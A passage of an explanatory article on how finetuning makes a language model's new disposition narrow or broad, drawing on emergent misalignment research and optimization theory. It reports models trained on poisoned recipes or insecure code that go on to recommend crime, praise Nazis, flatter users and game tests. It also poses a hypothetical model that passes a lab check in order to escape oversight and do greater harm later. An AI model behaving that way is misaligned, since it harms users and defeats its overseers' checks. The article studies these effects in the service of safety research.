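# How Finetuning Stores a New Disposition in a Language Model as a Narrow Rule, a Persona Trait or a Broad Value

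## Three forms a finetuned behavior can take

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The starting model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, in a stage called pretraining, and has usually already been finetuned into a chat assistant. Developers may finetune it again to give it a house style or make it refuse certain requests. This training often produces a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way. It is hard to predict how broadly the disposition will apply. Some finetuned models change only on the topic of their training examples, while others change on nearly every topic.

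A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A finetuning example usually pairs a user's request with a target answer. The training software computes a loss, which is large when the model assigns the target answer a low probability, and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. A finetuning run repeats this step many times.

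The finetuning procedure refers only to text in the dataset. Many settings of the weights give the target answers a high probability, and they can produce completely different answers to a question outside the dataset. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) gives a harmless example. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was finetuned on math problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training answer also included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%. The boxed math answers fit "box the answers to math problems" and "box every answer" equally well, and adding one sentence switched the model from the first rule to the second. However, a filler sentence that never mentioned boxes also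 raised the figure, to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

### A model that poisons fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had a language model write fish and seafood recipes, each with one dangerous ingredient or step. The recipe for baked cod calls for olive oil, garlic, thyme and a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic. Its tone is as friendly as any other recipe's. Suppose first that a model trains only on poisoned fish recipes and learns to produce them reliably. At least three different lessons fit that data.

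The model may have acquired a narrow conditional rule, a behavior that appears only when the input shares certain features with the training data, such as adding poison when the user asks for a fish recipe. It may have acquired a persona trait, a change in the character the model voices that shifts related behaviors together. In this case, the assistant has become a malicious character, and poisoning dinner is one of the things such a character does. Or it may have acquired a broad value, an end or standard that guides choices in new domains, even when it calls for acts unlike those trained. In this case, the end would be for people to come to harm.

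All three forms produce the oleander cod, so only prompts from outside the training set can distinguish them. Three simple ones are a request for a beef recipe, a remark from a user who is bored on a fishing trip, and a plea for quick money. In a fourth, more elaborate prompt, a school caterer tells the model it will send one fish recipe to a laboratory and, if the recipe proves safe, let the model write the menus for a hundred schools with no further checks. Giving a safe recipe would then put the model in a position to harm the most people.

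| Request | Narrow conditional rule | Persona trait | Broad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef recipe | Ordinary recipe | Often a dangerous one | A dangerous one |
| Bored on a fishing trip | Ordinary answer, unless the rule covers anything to do with fish | Hostile or reckless answer, much as for a road trip | Suggestions likely to injure someone |
| Quick money | Ordinary advice | Crime and fraud | Schemes that hurt people, profitable or not |
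| A safe fish recipe now would allow more harm later | Poisons the recipe anyway | Unclear; probably poisons it | Gives a correct recipe |

The model's behavior on the fishing trip is harder to predict than it seems, because the training requests are all for fish recipes but are also all about fish. A rule keyed to the broader description would apply to the fishing trip too. The beef recipe is uncertain only because of the simplification above. Dubiński and colleagues actually mixed their poisoned fish recipes with a larger number of sound recipes for other dishes, so the training directly taught the model how to handle beef. Their GPT-4o model (a chat model from OpenAI) then misbehaved on some sea-themed questions but answered the same questions normally without the sea theme.

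OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a real answer to the money question. Researchers had finetuned a GPT-4o model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to get money fast, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A rule about cars would not easily explain this answer. The answer fits a crooked character, which is the explanation OpenAI favors, but a single answer cannot rule out an aim of doing damage.

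### Telling the forms apart

A conditional rule should show up as a gap between behavior with the training cues and behavior without them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, turn this into a number. They finetune a model under one fixed system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), then test it under that prompt and under a range of others, leaving out any that ask for the behavior outright. If B is the rate at which the behavior appears, then

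narrowness = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts).

A large positive value means that the behavior is tied to its training prompt. A value near zero means that the behavior has spread, but only if it is also common, since a model that learned nothing scores zero as well. Among the behaviors that Zhao and colleagues trained under the same conditions, narrowness was 61.9 percentage points for mentioning goblins in reply to unrelated questions, 26.0 for sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong solution) and 18.5 for reward hacking (writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task). Narrowness is therefore a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which a rule stops being narrow. The value also depends on which other prompts the experimenter tries. If nobody tests the real cue, the model appears to have no rule.

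The corresponding test for a persona trait removes the training cues and looks for related changes elsewhere. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) define a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe". They train a model on unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and count its unsafe answers in others, such as cooking and home repair. This shows whether one behavior has spread to other topics, but a character includes more than one behavior, so a stronger test measures several.

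Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested finetuned models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abusive language. They removed items from the domain of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalized when it gives more of it. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and those models barely changed. Among the eight models they compared, some pairs had nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior but quite different profiles of misconduct. If this is right, "the model became bad" is too coarse a description of what finetuning did, and two models with equal scores may have acquired different traits.

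Values need a different kind of test, because a model's ends show in its choices. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that values are standards that guide action and are most apparent when challenged. They describe a situation with two possible actions, each favored by a competing value, and score which one the model chooses. Let *a* be the model's average score for a value before finetuning and *a′* its average score afterwards. If the score rises, the measured effect is (*a′* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), the share of the gap between *a* and the maximum score of 1 that finetuning closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore an effect of 0.5. If the score falls, the divisor is *a* instead.

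Such a shift doesn't fully establish what the model is tracking. In the fish data, fish, poison and injury to the diner always occur together, so a test has to separate them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with values and surface features. It showed models up to 40 choices by a fictional user who always preferred the option with both a particular value and a particular surface feature, such as one that was both less harmful and more formally worded. It then swapped the pairing and asked the models to predict the user's next choice. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value in only 30% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The models saw these examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights, so the result does not carry over directly to finetuning. It is still evidence against assuming that a model will learn the deeper of two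 lessons because a human reader would.

The school caterer is the same kind of test for the fish model. A correct recipe would be good evidence against the simple rule. A poisoned recipe would be weaker evidence for it, because a model that wants the greater harm might fail to see that waiting would achieve it. A correct recipe doesn't rule out a persona either, because a cunning poisoner would also wait. Behavior that serves no goal helps distinguish a persona from a broad value. If the finetuned model also sneers at women when a user asks about gender roles, a malicious character explains that better than an aim of injuring diners does.

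The three forms overlap, and some dispositions belong to two of them. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, finetuned a small model on answers that followed one of four moral outlooks, including a consequentialist one (judge acts by their results) and a deontological one (keep to moral rules whatever the results). Some of their models were trained on safety examples of only one kind, such as requests for help with harassment, yet they still endorsed general statements typical of the outlook behind their training answers. A consequentialist persona's chief trait is a value, so there may be no answer to whether the model learned a persona trait or a broad value.

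A value can also look like a rule. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to give weight to animal suffering in everyday advice on food, pets and pest control. Asked to set up a software project, it gave a normal technical answer and didn't mention animals. The behavior appears only on certain topics, as a rule-based behavior would, but this is because the value is relevant only to some requests. A rule can also determine when a persona appears. When Dubiński and colleagues gave their models the right cue, the models misbehaved on subjects far from anything in training, so a narrow condition triggered broad misbehavior.

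### Two senses of "where it is stored"

"Where a finetuned behavior is stored" can refer to the range of situations in which the behavior appears (fish recipes, anything about the sea, or everywhere) or to the part of the network that carries it. The tests above measure the range from the model's outputs. Describing the part of the network requires a few technical terms.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. The model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every text. Researchers can therefore locate a finetuned behavior in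 at least two ways, by finding which weights the training changed and which activations differ when the model acts on that change.

Full finetuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added beside them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. If W is 5,120 by 5,120 and the rank is 32, B is 5,120 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,120. Together they contain 327,680 numbers, compared with about 26 million in W. LoRA can then change W along at most 32 independent directions.

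A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it writes, leaving the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues record the residual stream over unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions, average each set and use the difference as the vector. If adding it to a model that has not been finetuned makes the model give unsafe advice, the vector can produce the behavior, but this does not show that finetuning works the same way. OpenAI notes that steering strong enough to cause misconduct sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short, and that full finetuning can cause subtler changes.

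The two senses of storage are distinct but related. For some behaviors, knowing where in the network a behavior is stored can help predict the range of situations in which it appears. Mukherjee and colleagues confined training to three neighboring layers at a time. When they trained on unsafe medical advice, unsafe answers about home repair rose along with the medical ones, and they rose more steeply when the first three layers were trained (a slope of 0.63) than when the last three were (0.37). Both slopes are on a scale that stretches out rates near 0 and 100%. For sycophancy, the depth of the trained layers made hardly any difference.

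### The emergent misalignment experiment

Much of the evidence on these questions traces back to one experiment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. After finetuning, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to Nadaf, 20% of its answers to 8 selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions the experimenters had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that follows finetuning on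 narrow harmful data.

They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational control, kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. As first reported, neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because its answers were the same as in the main experiment, so insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on whether the assistant's conduct could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

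The main effect has replicated well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure code with training on secure code for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, using full finetuning for the OpenAI models and LoRA for the others. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also found misalignment after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, at higher rates than after training on insecure code.

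The percentages need more careful interpretation than the effect does, because they depend on how answers are scored. Usually, a second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence condition keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. According to *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the original procedure also excludes refusals and answers that consist of unrelated code, so the misalignment rate is a share of the remaining answers.

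Small choices in this rule have large effects. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one fixed set of answers with different judges and also varied whether a score exactly on a threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The judge in Nadaf's study used only about ten different alignment scores, so a cutoff at 30 mostly counted how often it wrote one particular number, which may explain why the thresholds matter so much. Gupta and colleagues also finetuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were scored as misaligned. A rate of a few percent is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model has picked up anything like malice.

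Rates from different question sets cannot be compared. The 20% and 6% rates in the original result come from the same finetuned model, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might conclude that one model was three times as bad as another. Gupta and colleagues find that many studies use only about 50 questions and some fewer than 10, so a few provocative questions can determine the whole rate. Nadaf sensibly reports each rate with the questions that produced it, and compares it only with a control that was asked the same questions and scored by the same judge.

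## What simplicity means when a pretrained model is finetuned

Poisoned fish recipes fit all three lessons equally well, so which one a model acquires must depend partly on the learner. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one solution among the many that fit its data. For neural networks, researchers most often discuss simplicity bias, a preference for simple solutions.

It is tempting to derive a prediction from this at once. "Poison every recipe" is shorter than "poison the fish recipes", so a learner biased toward simplicity should end up with the broad version. That is too quick. The literature uses "simple" in at least five senses, and they can rank the same two solutions differently. Most of the theory also concerns networks that start from random weights, while finetuning starts from a model that already represents fish, recipes, poison and malicious characters.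 What should matter in finetuning is the cost of a change, given the features already there. (A feature, here, is any property of the text that the model represents in its activations.)

### Five measures

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a solution down. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as compression: a learner pays once for the model and again for everything the model fails to predict. Leaving out a constant, the expected cost of a model p on N examples is

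L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the length of p and D(p) is the number of bits per example that p wastes compared with the true pattern. A short, inaccurate model is cheaper when N is small. A longer and more accurate one becomes cheaper once N exceeds the difference in length divided by the difference in waste. To take invented numbers, suppose a narrow rule takes 300 bits more to state than a broad one but saves 0.1 bits per example. It then becomes the cheaper solution after 3,000 examples. If both rules predict the training data equally well, the longer one saves nothing, and no amount of data will make it cheaper. A dataset that contains only poisoned fish recipes is in that position.

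Parameter norm measures the size of the weights, usually as the sum of their squares. In some simple networks, gradient descent from small starting weights tends toward solutions with a small norm. Developers also often add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

Sharpness is the most that a small change to the finished weights can raise the loss. If θ is the solution and δ is a small change to it, sharpness is the largest value of L(θ + δ) − L(θ), where L is now the loss. A flat solution has low sharpness. The intuition is that a flat solution needs less precision in its weights and so should hold up better on new data.

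Sensitivity to input is a property of the behavior itself. It measures how often the output changes when a small part of the input changes. "Poison every recipe" has low sensitivity because swapping cod for beef doesn't affect whether the recipe is poisoned, while under the fish rule it does.

Finally, a solution may count as simple because training reaches it early. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why training loss often plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. During each plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the slope is zero although lower loss exists nearby, and behaves like a smaller network with fewer working units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). In linear networks, the data determine the order in which patterns are learned. A pattern whose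 correlation with the target has strength s at first grows like e^(st), so small differences in strength become large differences in timing. If two patterns have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, then when the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one has reached only about 0.03.

### Where the measures disagree

Parity is the standard example of a solution that is easy to state and hard to find. Take 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and let the answer be the product of three of them. Naming the three takes only about 17 bits, since there are 161,700 possible triples. But knowing two of them gives no advantage over guessing, so a learner gets almost no signal that it is close. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) quantifies this gap for a two-layer network that sees only noisy gradients. To represent a known product of k inputs, the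 network needs a number of neurons proportional to k, however many inputs there are. To discover an unknown product among D inputs, the diversity of its neurons multiplied by the number of fresh samples must grow roughly as D^(k−1). With k = 3, ten times as many inputs therefore require that quantity to be about a hundred times larger, while the number of neurons needed to represent the solution stays the same.

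Parity's description length depends on how it is measured. A short program can compute parity, but Marty and colleagues estimate length from how much loss a network accumulates on new examples before it has learned the pattern, so their measure would rate parity as complex. They acknowledge that the length depends on the learner. Parity is also highly sensitive to its input, because flipping any one of the relevant values flips the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on rules of this kind in which transformers had such a strong bias toward simplicity that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn.

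Norm and flatness have a different weakness. They describe the weights, so they can change while the behavior stays the same. If a network computes v·u·x with u = v = 1, the sum of squared weights is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the sum is about 100, but the outputs are identical. The second solution is also sharper, because changing v by 0.1 now shifts the output by x, ten times as much as before. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports this effect in a trained network, where rescaling the weights made sharpness jump and further training quickly brought it down again.

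Some definitions of sharpness correct for rescaling, but even these don't reliably predict how well a model generalizes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested several of them on models that included finetuned versions of CLIP, which links images to text, and BERT, an early language model. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with performance on new data, and in several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike the training set. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings in which some of the flattest two-layer networks fail on new data. Flatness therefore seems a poor basis for predicting which lesson a finetuned model has learned, unless there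 is some other reason to think it matters in that case.

For the fish recipes, the broad rule is simpler if simplicity means low sensitivity. Whether it is also simpler by the other measures depends on how the model represents fish, recipes and harm, and pretraining determines those representations.

### What recent work adds

Older experiments made simplicity bias look like a fixed trait of neural networks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gave networks several features, each sufficient to predict the label. The networks still classified perfectly when the complex features were scrambled but fell to chance when the simplest one was, so they had relied only on the simplest feature. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts two ways theorists had explained such a bias. Some sampled random weights and checked which functions came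 up most often among those that fit the data. Others built simplified models of training and studied what those models would learn.

In work from 2025 and 2026, the preference looks much more conditional. It depends partly on the amount of data. Marty and colleagues trained networks from scratch to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue, and some runs included a watermark, drawn from a large bank of patterns, that was reliable but hard to learn. With more data, networks went from using color to using the digit's shape, and then, in the watermark runs, to using the watermark. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with those the compression formula predicted, although the networks changed gradually where the formula has a sharp switch.

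How easy a function is to learn evidently depends on the model's architecture too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the fixed nonlinear functions inside a transformer with curves fitted to a particular task. On addition, the altered transformer learned two to three times as fast as the standard one. Most of these gains disappeared on other arithmetic and symbol tasks, where some altered models did worse than a standard transformer.

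The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, has received the most attention. Most developers use Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. On a small synthetic task, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary between two classes, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Muon, a newer optimizer, departs further from gradient descent by treating each weight matrix as a whole and evening out the update so that every direction in it gets the same step size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that in simple linear networks gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

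They then tested how this affects a network when two clues indicate the correct answer. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the answer. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small batches of examples) relied mainly on the digit, while networks trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed this result, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and gradient descent learned it first. So an optimizer's simplicity bias doesn't reliably prevent or cause the use of shortcuts. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found similarly mixed results in finetuned CLIP models, where a stronger bias went with better results on unfamiliar kinds of images but a weaker one went with better resistance to deliberately misleading images.

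A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues bears more directly on whether a model learns a narrow or a broad lesson. They trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent could count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2, which suggests that it had learned the five trained cases more or less separately. It is unknown whether this happens in large language models.

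Finetuning experiments provide some evidence that the meaning of "the smallest change" depends on the optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with Adam or Muon and finetuned them on math, instructions or code. For a given amount of new learning, models forgot least when finetuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. They suggest this is because each optimizer keeps its steps small by a different measure, and pretraining shapes the model so that changes that are small by its optimizer's measure do little damage. Adam roughly limits the largest change to any single weight, while Muon limits the most that a weight matrix's update can stretch any input. The tests measured forgetting as higher loss on ordinary web text, not how far a new disposition spreads.

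### The cost of a change

One natural assumption is that finetuning a model with pretrained weights θ₀ finds the weights θ that fit the new data with the smallest ‖θ − θ₀‖², the sum of the squared weight changes. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyze this assumption in networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent does find the smallest change in simple linear models, but for more complicated models they call the assumption a heuristic and test it experimentally. Their main result is that a network finetuned this way tends to reuse features from pretraining and, under some conditions, to rely on only a few of them.

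Marty and colleagues reach a similar view by considering description length. Pretraining has already stored much structure in the weights, so a solution that would take many bits to describe from scratch may take few to describe as an edit to those weights. This is an implication of their theory that they did not test. Still, it undermines the argument that "poison every recipe" must be simpler because it is shorter in English. If the model already has a sharp feature for fish recipes, attaching a behavior to it may take only a very small edit.

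Pretraining may also give different models fairly similar starting points. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the pretraining of nine models. The models learned to copy text early and to do multistep arithmetic late, and the order in which tasks passed a fixed accuracy was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.81). Liu, Sun and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also remark that notions of simplicity are often underspecified. Their result concerns skills, so it doesn't show whether features for topics and characters are equally similar across models.

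### A toy model

A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show how existing features could decide between a narrow lesson and a broad one. It is only an illustration. Let the strength of the new behavior be

b + a·w·x

where x is 1 for inputs in the training domain (fish recipes, say) and 0 for inputs that have nothing to do with it. The number a is how strongly the pretrained model represents the domain, and finetuning leaves it alone. Finetuning changes b, a general tendency toward the behavior, and w, which ties the behavior to the domain. Both start at zero.

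Suppose every training example comes from the domain and calls for strength L. Any pair with b + a·w = L fits perfectly. Raising b slightly raises the strength by the same amount, while raising w by that much raises it a times as much, so gradient descent always moves w by a times as much as b. Substituting w = a·b gives

b = L/(1 + a²) and w = a·L/(1 + a²)

which is also the solution with the smallest b² + w². Outside the domain x is 0, and the strength is just b. Half the behavior therefore appears outside the domain when a = 1, and a tenth when a = 3. Nothing in the training data differs between these two cases.

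Now add examples from outside the domain that demand zero. These force b = 0 and w = L/a. The sum of squares rises from L²/(1 + a²) to L²/a², so the extra cost of being narrow is L²/(a²(1 + a²)). With L = 1:

| Strength of the domain feature, a | Behavior outside the domain | b² + w² when nothing forbids spread | b² + w² when outside data demand zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
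| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Narrowness makes the sum of squares much larger only when the model represents the domain weakly. If the strength of that representation, a, is 3, narrowness adds 11% to the sum. If a is 0.5, the sum becomes five times as large.

Even the narrow solution leaks. An input with x = 0.5, such as a question about a fishing trip, gets a strength of a·(L/a)·0.5 = L/2, half the trained behavior, for any value of a. When a = 3, the same input would have had 0.55·L without the outside data, so those examples hardly affected it. They removed the general tendency, and there was little of that to remove. To bring the strength down at x = 0.5, the training data would have to include inputs of that kind, and the model would need a further feature that distinguishes them from recipes. (Strength is not frequency. If a model misbehaves only above some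 threshold, half the strength might produce no bad answers at all, or nearly as many as before.)

The model gives the general tendency a strength of 1, which is arbitrary. If pretraining also left a feature for malicious characters, with strength g, b would act through that feature, and the share of the behavior that appears outside the domain would become g²/(g² + a²). With g = 3 and a = 3, the share is back to a half. It depends on the relative strength of the two features, so a strong feature for fish would not keep the behavior narrow if the feature for malicious characters were just as strong.

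The optimizer changes the result too. Liu, Wang and Zhang treat Adam as a refinement of sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the slope only to choose the direction. In the toy model, sign descent keeps b equal to w and ends with b = L/(1 + a). At a = 3, this raises the share of the behavior that appears outside the domain from 0.10 to 0.25. At a = 0.5, it lowers the share from 0.80 to 0.67. Adam has parts that sign descent lacks, so these figures show only that the choice of optimizer can matter.

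One can fairly object that a has no fixed meaning, since a network could carry the same information about fish at three times the scale, and the toy model would then predict less spread. Gradient descent does respond to the scale at which a network stores a feature, so two models that recognize fish recipes equally well could generalize differently from the same data.

### How pretraining sets prices

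The toy model assumes a value for a. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the corresponding quantity from pretraining in a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. This network gives each input feature its own separate path to the output. The feature is multiplied by a hidden weight and then by an output weight, and the product of the two weights is the feature's effective weight. Each path has a positive and a negative copy, so the effective weight can start at zero and move in either direction. The network first trains on a pretraining task. Anguita and colleagues then keep the hidden weights, reset the output weights so that the network outputs zero for every input, and train on a second task.

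The hidden weights still reflect which features pretraining used. When finetuning adjusts an output weight, the effect on the answer is proportional to the hidden weight before it. A feature that pretraining used has a large hidden weight, so it needs a much smaller adjustment than an unused feature to change the answer by the same amount.

Their Theorem 4.1 turns this into a price list. Among all the solutions that fit the finetuning data, gradient descent (with very small steps, run until the training error is zero) reaches the one with the lowest total price. The price of giving a feature the new effective weight z is

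q(z) = (r/4)·[1 − √(1 + 4z²/r²) + (2z/r)·arcsinh(2z/r)]

with r = 2c(1 + λ)·[1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)] + γ².

Here β is the feature's effective weight at the end of pretraining, and r (the square root of the theorem's k) measures how available the feature is after pretraining. The overall size of the weights before pretraining is c, and the size of the output weights after the reset is γ. The balance between the layers is λ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the hidden weights start out larger than the output weights. The function arcsinh is nearly linear for small inputs and grows like a logarithm for large ones, so the penalty grows with the square of z when z is small compared with r, and almost in proportion to z when z is much larger than r.

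With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature with pretrained weight 1 has an r of about 2.02, and moving it by one unit incurs a penalty of about 0.23. For a feature that pretraining did not use, r is 0.04 and the same move incurs a penalty of about 1.81, nearly eight times as much. If both features appear in every finetuning example, the data determine only the sum of the two moves. The combination with the smallest total penalty divides the change in proportion to r, which puts about 98% of it on the feature from pretraining. In the fish recipe example, if a model had often used a feature for malicious characters and never one for poisoned fish, nearly all the change would go to the character feature. A model with the opposite history would learn the narrow rule from the same recipes.

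Changing the setup can weaken or erase this preference. With c = 10, the penalty for a unit move is about 0.0125 on either feature, so pretraining makes essentially no difference. With c back at 0.01 but λ = −0.999, the penalty is 3.30 for the used feature and 5.26 for the other, so the preference remains but is much weaker. Penalties are comparable only within the same setup. Anguita and colleagues sort the possibilities into four regimes, using two terms from earlier theory. In "lazy" learning, a network keeps its features roughly as they are and adjusts how much it uses each one. In "rich" learning, it reshapes them and tends to concentrate on a few.

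| Regime | Price of a move of size z | What finetuning prefers | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Proportional to z | A few features, old or new | λ near −1 and γ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Proportional to z²/β | Small moves on many features that pretraining used | c near 0 and λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Proportional to z² | Small moves on many features of any kind | Very large c or γ |
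| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between, and lower for features that pretraining used | A few of the features that pretraining used | Intermediate λ, with small c and γ |

The table gives z and β as positive sizes. How a behavior spreads depends mainly on whether the penalty grows with z or z². If the penalty is proportional to z, splitting a move between two features doesn't reduce it. If it grows with z², two half-sized moves on two features incur a smaller total penalty than one full move on one feature. With c = 0.01 and λ = 0, the penalty is 0.12 for a pair of half moves on used features and 0.23 for the single move. Finetuning would then spread a new behavior across all the features the training examples share, perhaps fish, cooking, a friendly tone and harm to the reader, and a new input with some of those features would get part of the behavior.

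Anguita and colleagues also prove that the more a network favors the features of pretraining, the less it can favor using only a few of them. The regime that depends strongly on pretraining generalizes best when the new task uses all the old features, the independent regime when it uses none of them, and the mixed regime when it uses only some.

### What diagonal networks leave out

A diagonal network adds up the effects of fixed features. It cannot combine "about fish" with "is a recipe" to form a new condition, so it can learn a rule for fish recipes only if a feature for them already exists. A transformer computes its features over many layers, and one change to a weight matrix can affect many of them at once. The theorem does not predict which features a language model has for topics or characters, or how easily it could form new ones.

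The training procedure differs as well. Developers do not reset a chat model's output to zero before finetuning it, so the new behavior has to displace existing behavior, such as giving safe recipes. They also use Adam, usually stop after a few passes through the data, and may train only LoRA matrices. The theory of Zhang and colleagues may not apply directly either, because the step-by-step learning it describes depends on very small starting weights. The same networks can learn smoothly from larger starting weights, and a pretrained model's weights are far from zero.

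Tests on larger networks partly support the theory. Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 98 kinds of object and finetuned it on two others, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Giving the earlier layers smaller starting weights improved accuracy after finetuning, as the theory predicts, though the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. They also tested small transformers on modular arithmetic. No one has worked out c, λ and γ for a language model, so it is unknown which of the four regimes such a model falls in. The nearest evidence is from Lippl and Lindsey, who found that image-recognition transformers already showed signs of relying on a small part of their pretrained features when finetuned, while another common type of image network did so only after they rescaled its weights.

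## Whether real models prefer the broad solution, and how the training method changes this

Theory doesn't settle whether a real language model learns the narrow lesson or the broad one more easily. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and concluded that the broadly misaligned solution is more efficient and more stable, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding as the broad solution being easier for the optimizer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues did obtain a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty. This penalty raises the loss when the finetuned model's next-token probabilities move away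 from the original model's.

So a narrow solution exists in at least some cases. It is less clear when ordinary finetuning, with no such penalty, will find it.

### Other learning schedules

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by changing how training proceeds. They first used LoRA to finetune three models (two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights, and Phi-4) on data such as insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. In most cases, the lower the loss on the training data, the more misaligned the model was on unrelated questions. Harmful content in the data may not fully explain this misalignment, because answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow also caused it. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers had this effect, though it was weaker for the upvoted ones.

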